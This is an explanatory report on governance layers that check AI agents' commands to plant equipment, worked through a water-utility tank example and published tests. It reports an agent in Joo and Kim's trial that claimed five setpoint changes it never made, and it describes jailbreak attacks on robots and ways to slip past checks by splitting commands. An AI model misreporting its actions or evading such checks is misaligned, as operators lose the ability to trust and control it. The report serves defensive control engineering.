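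*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and barring anyone who benefits from the agent's output from approving it. At the utility, that could mean the manager responsible for cutting the electricity bill does not also approve unusual pump speeds.

### Choosing a check for each action

Prior approval is best for rare, consequential actions that can wait. Later review is enough when mistakes are easy to reverse and do little harm in the meantime. When an action could cause harm before a person can respond, the plant needs automatic limits close to the equipment.

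| Action at the utility | Time available | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Open a maintenance ticket | Hours or days | Later review |
| Change pump speed within the approved range | About 30 minutes in the tank example | Automatic limits and a high-level alarm, then later review |
| Approve the night's schedule or a wider speed range | Hours before it starts | Prior approval |
| Close the pipeline valve for planned work | Hours to plan, but seconds before a surge | Prior approval, with local limits on flow and closing speed |
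| Stop a pump while pressure is climbing | Seconds | PLC or safety equipment acts without the agent |

This division also makes it easier to follow official advice to limit active control without a human, because only the few requests that deserve attention reach a person. The utility could test whether operators review these requests carefully by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong one, such as closing the valve at full flow, which the software would not carry out even if approved. If operators approve it, the utility should not count their approval as protection.

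## What would an intermediary governance layer do, step by step?

Once a utility has decided which of its agent's actions need approval and which need automatic limits, some component has to apply those decisions. Proponents of a governance layer want a single component to do this for every action. It would translate the agent's requests into commands that each system accepts, check them against the utility's decisions, and record what happened.

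The main argument for an intermediary layer is that no existing system has information about the whole action. When the utility's agent raises the pump's speed at 22:00, the firewall handles a connection, the SCADA server handles a login and a new value, and the price service handles a customer's request. Each can do its part correctly without information about the price notice that prompted the change or the manager who approved the schedule.

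*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes this case for office agents. If a firewall, login system, device check and data filter each decide separately, all four may approve an action that exceeds what the user delegated to the agent. Ordinary policy software also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so it can't easily account for what the agent has already read.

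*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes governing an agent at the point where it would cause an irreversible effect, and leaving its planning alone. This suits a plant because the limits then don't depend on which model the agent uses. A pump's maximum safe speed, for example, is the same after the utility switches to a new model. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, note that AI models and their tools change within days or weeks, while physical equipment can stay in service for decades.

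A trial on real equipment gives another reason to keep the check separate from the agent. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a South Korean test plant that produces very dry air. They gave each agent a goal and allowed it to change one setpoint, without telling it which one. Their safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Eleven of those were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's operating knowledge recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. These agents were following sensible engineering advice, but it took them beyond their permissions. They would probably have received fewer refusals if they had known the limits, but a plant can't rely on that.

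### The reference monitor and Simplex

The layer combines an idea from computer security with one from control engineering. The first is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

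At the water utility, the first requirement means closing every route from the agent to the pump that bypasses the layer. One forgotten engineering account on the SCADA server would let the agent get around it. The second requirement means preventing the agent from accessing the layer's rules or the screen on which people approve requests.

The third is the hardest to meet, because a layer that handles tickets, electricity prices and old controller protocols soon becomes a large program. A sensible compromise is to keep the decision code small, with little more than lists and numerical limits, and put the translation in separate code.

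A reference monitor can only permit or refuse a request. That is enough to protect a file, because a refused request leaves the file unchanged. But if the governance layer refuses a request to slow a pump, the pump keeps filling the tank at the same rate.

Control engineers address this with the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the equipment. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that the monitor switches to the safe controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. It has to switch while the safe controller still has time to recover.

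At the utility, the agent is the untrusted controller. The backup could be the PLC program that ran the pump before the agent was introduced. That program starts the pump when the tank level falls to 3 metres and stops it at 4.5 metres.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for protecting physical systems with learned components, because testing and verification can't anticipate everything such systems will do. However, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that Simplex is difficult to apply to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty probabilistic reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware.

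A Simplex monitor usually watches a controller that acts continuously, whereas an agent makes separate requests. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore uses a gate, which checks each change to a company's cloud systems before it takes effect. A command to change a pump's speed needs both a gate and a monitor. The agent sends the command once, so a gate can stop it beforehand. But if the command goes through, the pump runs at the new speed for minutes or hours, so a monitor also has to watch the tank and take over if necessary.

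### One pump command from start to finish

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that control physical machines, gives the layer duties before, during and after an action. They include checking policy, monitoring, interrupting, handling human approval, recovering from failures and keeping records. For a single command at the water utility, the sequence might go as follows.

One night the tank level is already 4.0 metres when the cheap electricity rate begins. The agent proposes running pump 2 at 1,300 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes.

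The agent's program submits each proposal as a form with fixed fields, so the layer doesn't have to interpret free text. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) designed such a form for factory equipment in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. It contains the action, the machine, the values, the time of the decision, how long the decision stays valid and the plant conditions it assumes. The software rejects any form with a field it doesn't support. Otherwise, if an agent asked for a slower fallback speed, the software might ignore that field and carry out the original command.

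The actions need equally exact definitions. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a catalogue that defines each permitted action before deployment. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" would be exact enough, but "Block suspicious traffic" would also need to specify the protocol, endpoints, duration and approval path.

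The layer then verifies the agent's identity, traces the task back to the manager who approved the schedule, and applies the intersection of permissions. It also adds the utility's own conditions, because the agent may omit an important one. When D'Agati and colleagues tested a restart command that omitted the condition "the line is running", their software released the command after every pause by an operator. Once the operator's policy added the condition automatically, the software blocked all such commands.

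Next, the layer reads the tank's level and the pump's flow from the plant. Joo and Kim's layer also checks whether a person has recently changed a setting, so that the agent doesn't undo an operator's work. If a reading is missing, the layer should not assume that all is well. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates confirmed violations, which lead to a refusal, from unknown facts, which put the action on hold.

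A routine speed change needs no approval, but rarer and more serious actions do. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent for PLC programming with four levels of access. The lowest allows only written advice, and at the highest, an engineer must approve loading the program onto the PLC. If approval takes several minutes, the layer has to read the plant's state again afterwards.

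The layer now translates the request into the controller's protocol and sends it with an expiry time of 22:15. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes translation software that rejects invalid addresses and command types before anything reaches the network, and reads each value back after writing it. These checks, which were tested on simulators, would catch a malformed command but not a valid speed sent to the wrong pump.

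The layer reads the setpoint back from the PLC and waits for the flow to rise to about 92 litres per second, because a PLC can accept a command that has no effect on the process.

The agent must not supply this confirmation itself. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, an agent issued no commands for more than three hours, yet during that time it reported five setpoint changes and said it had read back the values for four of them. D'Agati and colleagues' software marks an action as confirmed only when the controller or actuator reports the effect, and otherwise leaves the effect as "unknown".

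Finally, the layer completes the action's record. It should also record refusals and the reasons for them. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice to industrial operators, uses a separate evaluator that reports the first check an action failed. An engineer who reads "refused: tank limit" can tell at once whether to correct the agent or the rule.

In outline, the program looks like this:

The governance layer checks each proposal from an agent in four steps, and refuses it at the first step it fails, giving that step as the reason. The format check refuses a proposal that has missing or unknown fields. The identity check refuses it if the agent or its delegation is invalid. The policy check refuses it if it exceeds the agent's permissions. The approval check refuses it if it needs approval and nobody gives it.

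    s = fresh readings from the plant
    if a reading is missing or too old:       refuse "unknown state"
    if p would exceed a limit, given s:       refuse "envelope"

    send p to the controller with its expiry time
    value  = setpoint read back from the controller
    effect = change measured in the process
    record p, s, value and effect
```

Each refusal also produces a record. A fuller version would also check the plant's state before asking for approval, so that nobody wastes time on an impossible request.

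Some actions can be reversed. Joo and Kim's test program restored the original setpoint after every run and read it back to confirm it. But restoring a setpoint does not restore the process, because lowering the pump's speed leaves the extra water in the tank. Tallam classifies actions as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requires explicit permission for irreversible ones. Closing the pipeline valve counts as irreversible because reopening it won't repair a burst pipe.

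Stop commands need a separate route. Refusing commands in uncertain cases is suitable for starting a machine, but it could block a stop when it is most needed. D'Agati and colleagues therefore exempt stops from the checks on plant state and elapsed time. The operator's policy, not the agent, determines which actions count as stops.

A stop also cancels earlier commands still waiting to go to the same machine. In a test without this cancellation, the software released a restart command after the stop in 238 of 330 trials; with it, this never happened. The utility would have to choose its list of stops carefully. Slowing pump 2 to a standstill could go on the list, but closing the pipeline valve could not, although both stop the water.

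### The tank calculation

The operating envelope is the range of process conditions within which operation is considered safe. For the tank, the layer permits a pump setting only if:

**level + net inflow × duration ÷ area < limit**

The tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and overflows at 4.6 metres. At 1,300 revolutions per minute, the pump delivers 92 litres per second, or about 331 cubic metres an hour. The town is using about 91 cubic metres an hour, so the net inflow is about 240.

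For the 15-minute command, the predicted level is:

4.0 + 240 × 0.25 ÷ 200 = 4.3 metres

The command passes. For a 60-minute command, the result is:

4.0 + 240 × 1 ÷ 200 = 5.2 metres

The layer rejects it. The pump speed and the agent's permissions are the same in both cases, so a rule that checked only the speed would have allowed both.

The layer has to use the higher net inflow expected at the new speed and allow for error in the demand forecast. One cautious method is to assume that the town stops using water. The net inflow is then 331 cubic metres an hour, and the level after 15 minutes is about 4.41 metres. This is still below the limit, so the utility could do without a forecast for a command this short.

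The agent can't get around the limit by splitting a long command into short ones. If it asks for another 15 minutes at 22:15, the calculation starts from 4.3 metres and gives exactly 4.6 metres, which is not below the limit, so the layer rejects the request.

This protection depends on the level sensor. If the sensor sticks at 4.0 metres, every extension passes and the tank overflows. A second sensor would help, as would comparing the level reading with the flow meter, since 80 cubic metres of water can't enter the tank without raising its level.

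The formula covers only one hazard. A request to slow the pump needs a similar calculation with a minimum level, so that the town keeps its supply and a reserve for fires. Pipeline pressure needs its own rule. A chemical reactor, where temperature and pressure affect each other, may need a simulation instead of a formula.

### When the command expires

The 15-minute prediction is valid only if the rapid filling stops at 22:15. If the layer merely marks the command as expired in its own records, the PLC keeps the pump at 1,300 and the tank overflows at 22:30.

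Returning to the previous speed isn't enough either. At 1,100 revolutions per minute the pump delivers about 70 litres per second, which is still 161 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. Starting from a water level of 4.3 metres, the tank would overflow about 22 minutes later.

When the command expires, control should therefore return to the PLC's own level program, which stops the pump at 4.5 metres. The timer should also run in the PLC, so that it works even if the agent, the layer and the network all fail.

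A layer that fails closed refuses all actions when its checking component is unavailable. This blocks new commands but does not stop a pump already running. The timer and the level program make the pump fail safe, meaning a failure leaves the process in a safe condition.

If an operator has switched the pump to manual in the meantime, the expiry should not change the operator's setting. An old PLC may have no room for a timer. The utility could run one on the relay server instead, but if that server failed, only the float switch would be left to prevent an overflow.

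### The Five-Plane architecture

Tallam's June 2026 design describes in detail how a governance layer could work with a company's existing security systems. It divides governance into five "planes". The reasoning plane makes the decision, and the other four carry it out.

| Plane | Task | Possible use at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Judges each action, using the agent's plan, delegated authority and earlier actions | Compare a pump request with the night-rate schedule |
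| Network | Controls which systems can communicate, and how often | Let the agent's server reach only the relay server |
| Identity | Issues short-lived credentials | Grant access to pump 2 for 15 minutes |
| Endpoint | Checks the computer on which the action runs | Block requests from a server with unexpected software |
| Data | Limits what the agent can retrieve | Supply hourly prices without the notices field |

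The reasoning plane sends an instruction to each of the other planes, and each reports whether it carried out its instruction. The layer combines these reports with the original decision in one signed record. The company's policy determines which planes must finish before the action goes ahead. If one of those planes fails, the action does not proceed. The other planes can finish later, and if one of them fails, the layer tries to reverse the action.

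The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the tool's input values, is about to act, and receives the result, and when the layer seals the record. The plan is the most useful point to intervene because it shows the combined effect of several steps before any of them happens. But current agent software makes the plan available for checking less often than any other point, while nearly all of it allows a check just before the action.

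Apart from allowing or blocking an action, the layer has six possible responses:

- **Pause** the agent until a condition is met.
- **Escalate** the decision to a person or another authority.
- **Narrow** the agent's permissions.
- **Modify** the request.
- **Defer** the action, with a deadline for the condition it depends on.
- **Roll back** to an earlier state.

Pausing and deferring overlap a good deal. Narrowing is the most interesting for a plant. In Tallam's example, an agent has to summarise a confidential financial report. When the agent chooses the tool for reading the report, the layer removes the agent's permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The water utility could similarly remove the agent's access to the valve for the rest of the session once the agent has read text from an outside service. The false price notice would then fail even if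 the agent had permission to isolate a leak that night.

Modifying requests is riskier in a plant. If the layer shortened the 60-minute pump command to 15 minutes, the agent would have to revise the rest of its schedule, and an investigator would have to work out whether the agent or the layer set the final value. Refusing the command and giving a reason is simpler, and the agent can then propose 15 minutes itself.

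Tallam also ties approval to an action's effect instead of its name. If a company requires approval for external email, an agent could still send information outside by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the invitation contains the details. Requiring approval for every way of sending information out would cover both. Similarly, the utility should require approval for anything that moves the pipeline valve, whether the agent uses a "close valve" tool or writes a position of 0% through a general-purpose tool.

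To handle delegation, the design keeps a signed chain from the original user to the acting agent, which may do only what every link in the chain allows. The chain covers the people and agents in the intersection rule but not the state of the plant.

Tallam tested the core of the design in software. The software calculated permissions correctly for all 5,000 random delegation chains, and the average decision took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds. A separate test deleted single entries from a log in which each entry was linked to the one before. Checking the links detected 88.2% of the deletions, but it couldn't detect the deletion of the last entry because no later entry linked back to it. Checking the log against a regular signed statement of where it ended detected every deletion.

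These results show that the decision logic works and is fast. They are much weaker evidence about a complete system, because the program only simulated the agent and the other four planes. Issuing a credential takes tens of milliseconds, according to Tallam, and detailed data checks can take seconds.

The design is for business systems, and its main gap for a plant is that none of the five planes covers the physical process. Tallam considers extra planes for monitoring, compliance and the AI model, and argues that five are enough, but doesn't consider one for equipment. The design allows the utility to attach the tank calculation to a permission as a condition, but the utility would still need trustworthy readings and a controller that enforces the expiry time. In practice, it would have to add its controllers and sensors as a sixth plane.

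### Where the checks should run

A gateway sits between the agent and other systems and forwards or blocks the agent's requests. The agent keeps its own credentials, so it can bypass the gateway through any path the firewall rules leave open.

A broker holds the credentials and carries out the actions, so the agent can only request them. An attacker who takes over the agent's server would then find no SCADA password there, although the broker becomes a more valuable target. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* mentions several 2026 proposals of this kind. For the water utility, a broker on the relay server is probably the better choice, because the utility's old PLCs have no accounts.

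Local enforcement puts the check in the controller or right beside it. The controller has little information about managers, schedules or price notices, but it has the most current information about the equipment.

Gateways and brokers usually work from a copy of the plant's state, which is always slightly out of date. D'Agati and colleagues measured the consequences on a simulated assembly station. In their scenario, an AI planner asks to restart a conveyor, and an operator pauses the line just after the request. The controller ran its program every 10 milliseconds.

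| Last check | Commands that acted on a paused line |
|---|---|
| Central software, using a copy of the line's state | 567 of 1,100 |
| Controller, using its own state | 0 of 1,100 |

The researchers timed the pauses to explore this weakness, so operators of a real plant should not expect half their commands to go wrong. But a faster central check would not remove the problem. On the trial network, most of the pauses that escaped came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the request. Over a long-distance connection, pauses that came 160 to 200 milliseconds after the request often escaped too.

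A local check can still miss an outdated command. If the operator pauses the line to clear a jam and restarts it before an earlier command arrives, a simple check passes because the line is running again. In 285 of 1,000 such trials, the controller carried out a command from before the interruption.

The solution is a version number that the controller increases whenever the line's state changes. The layer includes the number it last read in the command, and the controller refuses the command if that number differs from the current one. This blocked all 1,000 outdated commands. At the utility, it would stop an old pump command from taking effect after an operator had switched the pump to manual and back.

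The version number must cover only what matters to the command. When D'Agati and colleagues used one number for the controller's entire state, including three measurements that each changed 100 times a second, the controller carried out none of the valid commands. When the number covered only the line's state, the controller refused none of the 800 valid commands. All of these tests used software controllers, so the utility would need to repeat them on its own equipment.

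A delay of 200 milliseconds is irrelevant to a tank that rises 2 centimetres a minute, but it matters for a valve. The utility could divide the checks like this:

| Check | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Identity, delegation and task | Central layer |
| Risky combinations with earlier actions | Central layer |
| Human approval | Central layer |
| Tank calculation | Central layer, with a high-level cut-off in the PLC |
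| Changes since the layer's last reading | PLC |
| Flow limit and minimum closing time for the valve | PLC |
| Expiry timer and return to the level program | PLC |
| Emergency shutdown | Safety instrumented system or float switch |

The layer stays outside fast control loops. It can decide whether to set the pump's target to 1,300 revolutions per minute, but the PLC holds the motor at that speed on its own. D'Agati and colleagues intend their software to handle single commands within milliseconds to seconds, which is slower than the fastest automatic protections. Morabito and Tatipamula likewise want physical agents to react locally and use the cloud for strategy, learning and large-scale optimisation.

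The layer also never replaces the safety instrumented system, which has to work when the layer is wrong. D'Agati and colleagues keep emergency stops on a path that bypasses their software. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* includes a fixed rule against unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems. The utility can go further and give the layer no connection to its safety equipment. If a mistake in the layer's rules lets the 60-minute command through, the float switch will still cut the pump's power before the tank overflows.

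## How well have such layers performed in deployments and tests?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete governance layer in a working water, power or manufacturing plant. Researchers have tested parts of such a layer on a cloud network, robots, ordinary computer tools, a simulated chemical process and one real test plant.

### Permissions in a live cloud network

The best evidence from everyday use comes from cloud computing. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft describe eight months in which more than 20 AI agents helped run a network spanning hundreds of data centres. Every request from an agent has to pass five layers of permission, any of which can refuse it.

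| Layer | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Who may use the system at all | Members of a security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | The network map, but not the service that reaches devices |
| Function | Which operations within a service | Read a device's details, but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values the agent may enter | No environment whose name begins with "prod" |
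| Context | When, and on how much equipment | Only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

Each request also carries a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's identity and details of the incident. The system allows only what all three permit, so an agent can't exceed the rights of the person behind it, and the log records both. This is close to the intersection rule for the water utility, but it doesn't take the state of the plant into account. The system also requires the person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues list as a weakness for incidents outside working hours. The utility's agent starts at 21:50, so the operations manager would have to stay logged in all evening.

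Over the eight months, the system recorded no unauthorised changes by the agents. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Authorisation took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% of decisions took 8.1 milliseconds or less. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. If that rate applies to the agents' 450 operations a day, the system wrongly refuses one or two of them daily.

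The absence of unauthorised writes has limited significance because the system itself defines which writes are authorised. Agents had no permission to change network devices or the core platform directly. For such changes, they had to hand the job to a playbook, a fixed program that engineers had already written and tested. The result is good evidence that this barrier held, provided the logs would have recorded any write that bypassed it.

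A count of zero unauthorised writes is little evidence that the permitted changes were good ones. An agent could misdiagnose a fault and start an approved playbook on the wrong device, and the count would stay at zero. If the utility's policy left out the flow limit, closing the pipeline valve at full flow would also be an authorised write. Malik and colleagues report 1,474 playbook runs but not how many made matters worse, and they do not compare outages with and without the agents.

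Playbooks would still be worth copying in a plant. The utility could write one for isolating a leak, with the safe order of steps built in, and the agent would only decide when to ask for it. But an unusual fault may have no playbook.

### Blocking harmful actions without blocking useful ones

A layer can block every harmful action by refusing everything, so its blocking rate means little without its rate of false refusals. Fokou (2026) measured both rates in *PARALLAX*.

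In Fokou's design, the language model runs in a process that can only propose actions, and a separate process checks and executes them. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. Harder ones go to pattern-matching rules and a small text classifier, then to a second language model, and finally to a person. The second model receives only the proposed action, without the conversation that led to it. This makes the model harder to manipulate, but sometimes leaves it without the context to judge an action correctly.

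The test assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. Fokou bypassed the agent's model and sent 280 harmful actions and 50 ordinary ones directly to the checks.

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked | Ordinary actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

Few operators would accept the strictest configuration. Most of its false refusals came from the classifier, which was trained to detect malicious text and flagged ordinary files and emails as attacks.

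The default result looks much better, but Fokou reached it by adding rules after early tests exposed gaps, so it probably overstates how well the software would handle new attacks. A test with no false refusals in 50 attempts is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. For an agent that makes 50 changes a day, that could mean three wrongly refused commands daily.

The test covered actions such as deleting files, running commands and sending emails. Fokou's software can save a copy of a file before changing it, but a saved copy cannot reverse a physical action such as letting water into a tank. Fokou writes that use in critical infrastructure would require "substantially more validation", including extensive simulation and certification under the relevant safety standards.

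Robots resemble industrial plants more closely than purely digital systems do, because their mistakes have physical effects. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a guard called RoboGuard on a wheeled robot that uses a language model to plan its movements. The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, combines these rules with a map of the surroundings and writes precise constraints, such as a ban on entering a particular area. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against these constraints.

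Researchers tested RoboGuard by attacking a robot with 70 prompts in several simulated environments. The prompts asked it to do harmful things, such as block an emergency exit or run into someone. When the requests were disguised in the most effective way, the robot carried out unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could inspect RoboGuard's internal state and adapt their prompts succeeded 5.2% of the time. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks. In a trial with a real robot, the same kind of attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it.

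RoboGuard's remaining failures came from the constraints, for example when the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The software can guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints cover every danger. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned step by step and 12.8% of the time when it did not.

Engineers at a plant can avoid part of this problem by writing the limits for a pump or valve themselves. However, Ravichandran and colleagues warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that its type of logic may not suit hazards that depend on a system's dynamics, such as a pressure surge.

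### Noticing trouble after an action has started

An action that is safe when it begins can become unsafe while it runs. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tests a layer that checks actions beforehand and monitors them as they run. The test used a simulated robot arm on a moving base, with 1,000 trials for each method. In half the trials, the agent requested an action it had no permission to take. In the rest, a problem arose partway through, such as too much force or a person coming too close. A separate experiment measured how well each method recovered from failures such as a dropped grasp.

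| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Problems detected during the action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Simple fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each robot skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Two designs with stronger checks beforehand | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% and 38.3% |
| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The full layer was no better than the two stronger designs at stopping unauthorised actions. Its advantage came from monitoring and a planned way to recover. None of the methods refused a legitimate request, but permitted and forbidden actions were very easy to tell apart in the simulation, and the researchers expect some false refusals in real use.

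The detection rate of 61.3% largely reflects a setting the researchers chose. Their simulated monitor detects a problem with a probability that depends on the environment. At its most sensitive setting, it detected 96.4% of problems, but the researchers did not report how often it raised false alarms at that setting.

The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checks for people only in environments marked as shared with them. The same failure could easily occur in a plant. If a pump room is not marked as shared, the layer may not detect a technician who has come to repair the flow meter.

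One of the two designs with stronger checks imitates RoboGuard, but its 0% detection rate does not fairly represent the original. In the trial with a real robot, RoboGuard kept checking new plans as the robot explored. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from driving into them.

### Tests on industrial processes

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most informative simulation of an industrial process. It simulates a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling and condensing it repeatedly. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the column's two products, and a conventional controller adjusted the column to meet them.

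A gate checked each proposal first. It copied the current state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets and tested the result against nine limits. If the proposal would break a limit, the gate used the last target it had accepted.

Rosenthal first compared the agent, without the gate, with model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans ahead using a mathematical model. Error was measured as the products' total deviation from their specified purity over time. The agent's near-worst error was about a third of the conventional controller's when the column had to move to a new operating point, but about ten times the controller's when the column had to stay steady after a disturbance. A second language model was also worse than the controller at keeping the column steady, though by less, and it failed to complete most runs that involved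 a new operating point.

The gate helped with one serious failure. When the flow of liquid into the column suddenly increased, the agent treated the disturbed purity as its new target in 6 of 10 runs and followed it away from the specification. Adding the gate reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49.

The gate limited the damage but did not repair it, and no run returned to the specification within the hour. The agent had changed its target gradually, and each early step looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target was already wrong. Without any gate, adding one sentence to the agent's instructions prevented the failure in all ten runs and reduced the median error to 0.13. That is a strong argument for clear instructions, but an operator can only add such a sentence after discovering the misunderstanding.

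Rosenthal also recorded what happened each time the gate intervened in a larger set of runs:

| Result of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong target with the specified one | 318 |
| Replaced the specified target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |
| **Total** | **590** |

Of these 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the specified purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny, normal overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step. The water utility would make the same mistake if it set the tank's target level at the maximum permitted level.

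Under some conditions, the gate blocked 11 of the agent's 12 proposals in every run, and control improved. After one disturbance, for example, the median error fell from 0.198 to 0.061. The column kept its specified targets, so the improvement came from removing the agent's influence, and a plant with this result could save money by running without the agent.

The gate intercepted 100% of violations, but Rosenthal points out that this is true by definition, because the gate's own calculation determines what counts as a violation. The gate also tested proposals on an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas a model of a real plant always contains errors.

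Other researchers use similar checks. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a forward simulation for setpoint changes in a simulated chemical plant. Vyas and Mercangöz stress that passing the check in their own simulator means only that the simulator can carry out the command, which may still fail to prevent a shutdown.

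Joo and Kim ran the test closest to a working plant, and their safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Their dry-air plant is a research facility, but a PLC controls its commercial equipment and several research groups use it daily. The agents had to raise either the temperature of a test chamber or the moisture of the air leaving it.

They reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. All eight moisture runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The other two started with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent sent no commands for three hours, and the other ended early after five refusals in a row.

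These results describe the air itself. They are more useful than a count of accepted commands because, as Zhou and colleagues found, a controller can accept a write that has no lasting physical effect.

The refusals are harder to interpret because Joo and Kim did not test what the refused commands would have done. Some may have been harmless or even helpful. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits for that run, and ten were for too large a change. In the temperature task, Joo and Kim asked for a rise of 0.6 °C, while the layer's limit on total change allowed only about 0.5 °C. The smaller rise was enough to enter the target range, but an agent trying to follow its instructions exactly would exceed the limit.

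A limit on total change could still have stopped the gradual drift in Rosenthal's column, because it applies to the sum of the small steps. The utility could use one to restrict how far its agent can lower the tank's minimum level in 2-centimetre steps.

Joo and Kim made no runs without the safety layer, so their results can't show how much it helped or got in the way. Nobody changed a setting by hand during the runs, so the layer's protection for operators' changes went untested. The chamber also takes an hour to warm up, which makes it a forgiving process to control, much more like the utility's tank than its pipeline valve.

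### How much delay the checks add

The delay a check adds depends mainly on whether it uses an AI model. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, checks using fixed rules inside a single program took less than a microsecond. The paper estimates that each message between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds. The 3.2-millisecond delay in Malik and colleagues' network is better evidence because that network is in daily use.

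Fokou's fixed rules also took less than a millisecond. The text classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, although Fokou attributes most of that to inefficient software and expects to reduce it. Checks that involved the second language model took a median of 2.1 seconds, and one in a hundred took more than about 4.8 seconds. RoboGuard also calls a language model for each check, but Ravichandran and colleagues report the amount of text it processes rather than the time it takes.

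None of these measurements includes a reading from plant equipment. The calculation for the utility's tank needs no AI model and would take almost no time, but the layer might have to wait up to a minute for a new water-level reading.

### What has been measured and what has not

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, concludes that the field still needs standard tests of how well the models control things. Until such tests exist, results from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

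| Measure | Results so far | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 277 of 280 harmful computer actions (Fokou); unsafe robot plans cut from 92.3% to 2.3% (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Share of physically dangerous commands blocked in a working plant |
| False refusals | 0.3% in a cloud network (Malik and colleagues); 0 of 50 or 18 of 50, depending on the configuration (Fokou) | How often a layer refuses an urgent plant command, and the harm this causes |
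| Delay | 3.2 milliseconds on average (Malik and colleagues); about 2 seconds with AI models (Fokou) | Total delay, including a fresh plant reading and any human approval |
| Task completion | 12 of 14 runs on a real test plant (Joo and Kim) | The same tasks on the same plant without the layer |
| Physical outcome | Moisture and temperature in the target range (Joo and Kim); smaller purity errors in a simulated column (Rosenthal) | Damage, injuries or outages prevented over months of normal operation |

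## What are the objections to a single governance layer, and what are the alternatives?

Even a layer that performed well in tests could be a poor choice for a particular plant, because it costs money and staff time and gives attackers one very valuable system to break into. Some of the most candid criticism comes from people who build such layers. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a layer for business agents that their company, Aurite AI, is testing in a few private pilots, and they state what it costs to run.

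### The price of one layer

The most obvious objection is delay. Before an agent can act, its request has to cross the network and pass a policy check, and the layer has to save the decision. Each signed record also depends on the one before it, so simultaneous requests have to queue. The layer could respond first and sign the record a moment later, but in the meantime someone could alter the record undetected. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat the timing of the signature as a decision about security as well as speed. A water utility whose agent makes 50 changes a day would hardly notice the queue.

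The other drawbacks matter more to a small organisation. Every agent needs a sidecar, a companion program that obtains and renews its credentials, and Oswal and Cadeddu call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. A governed agent also needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one that does the same job. Most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the work the first did.

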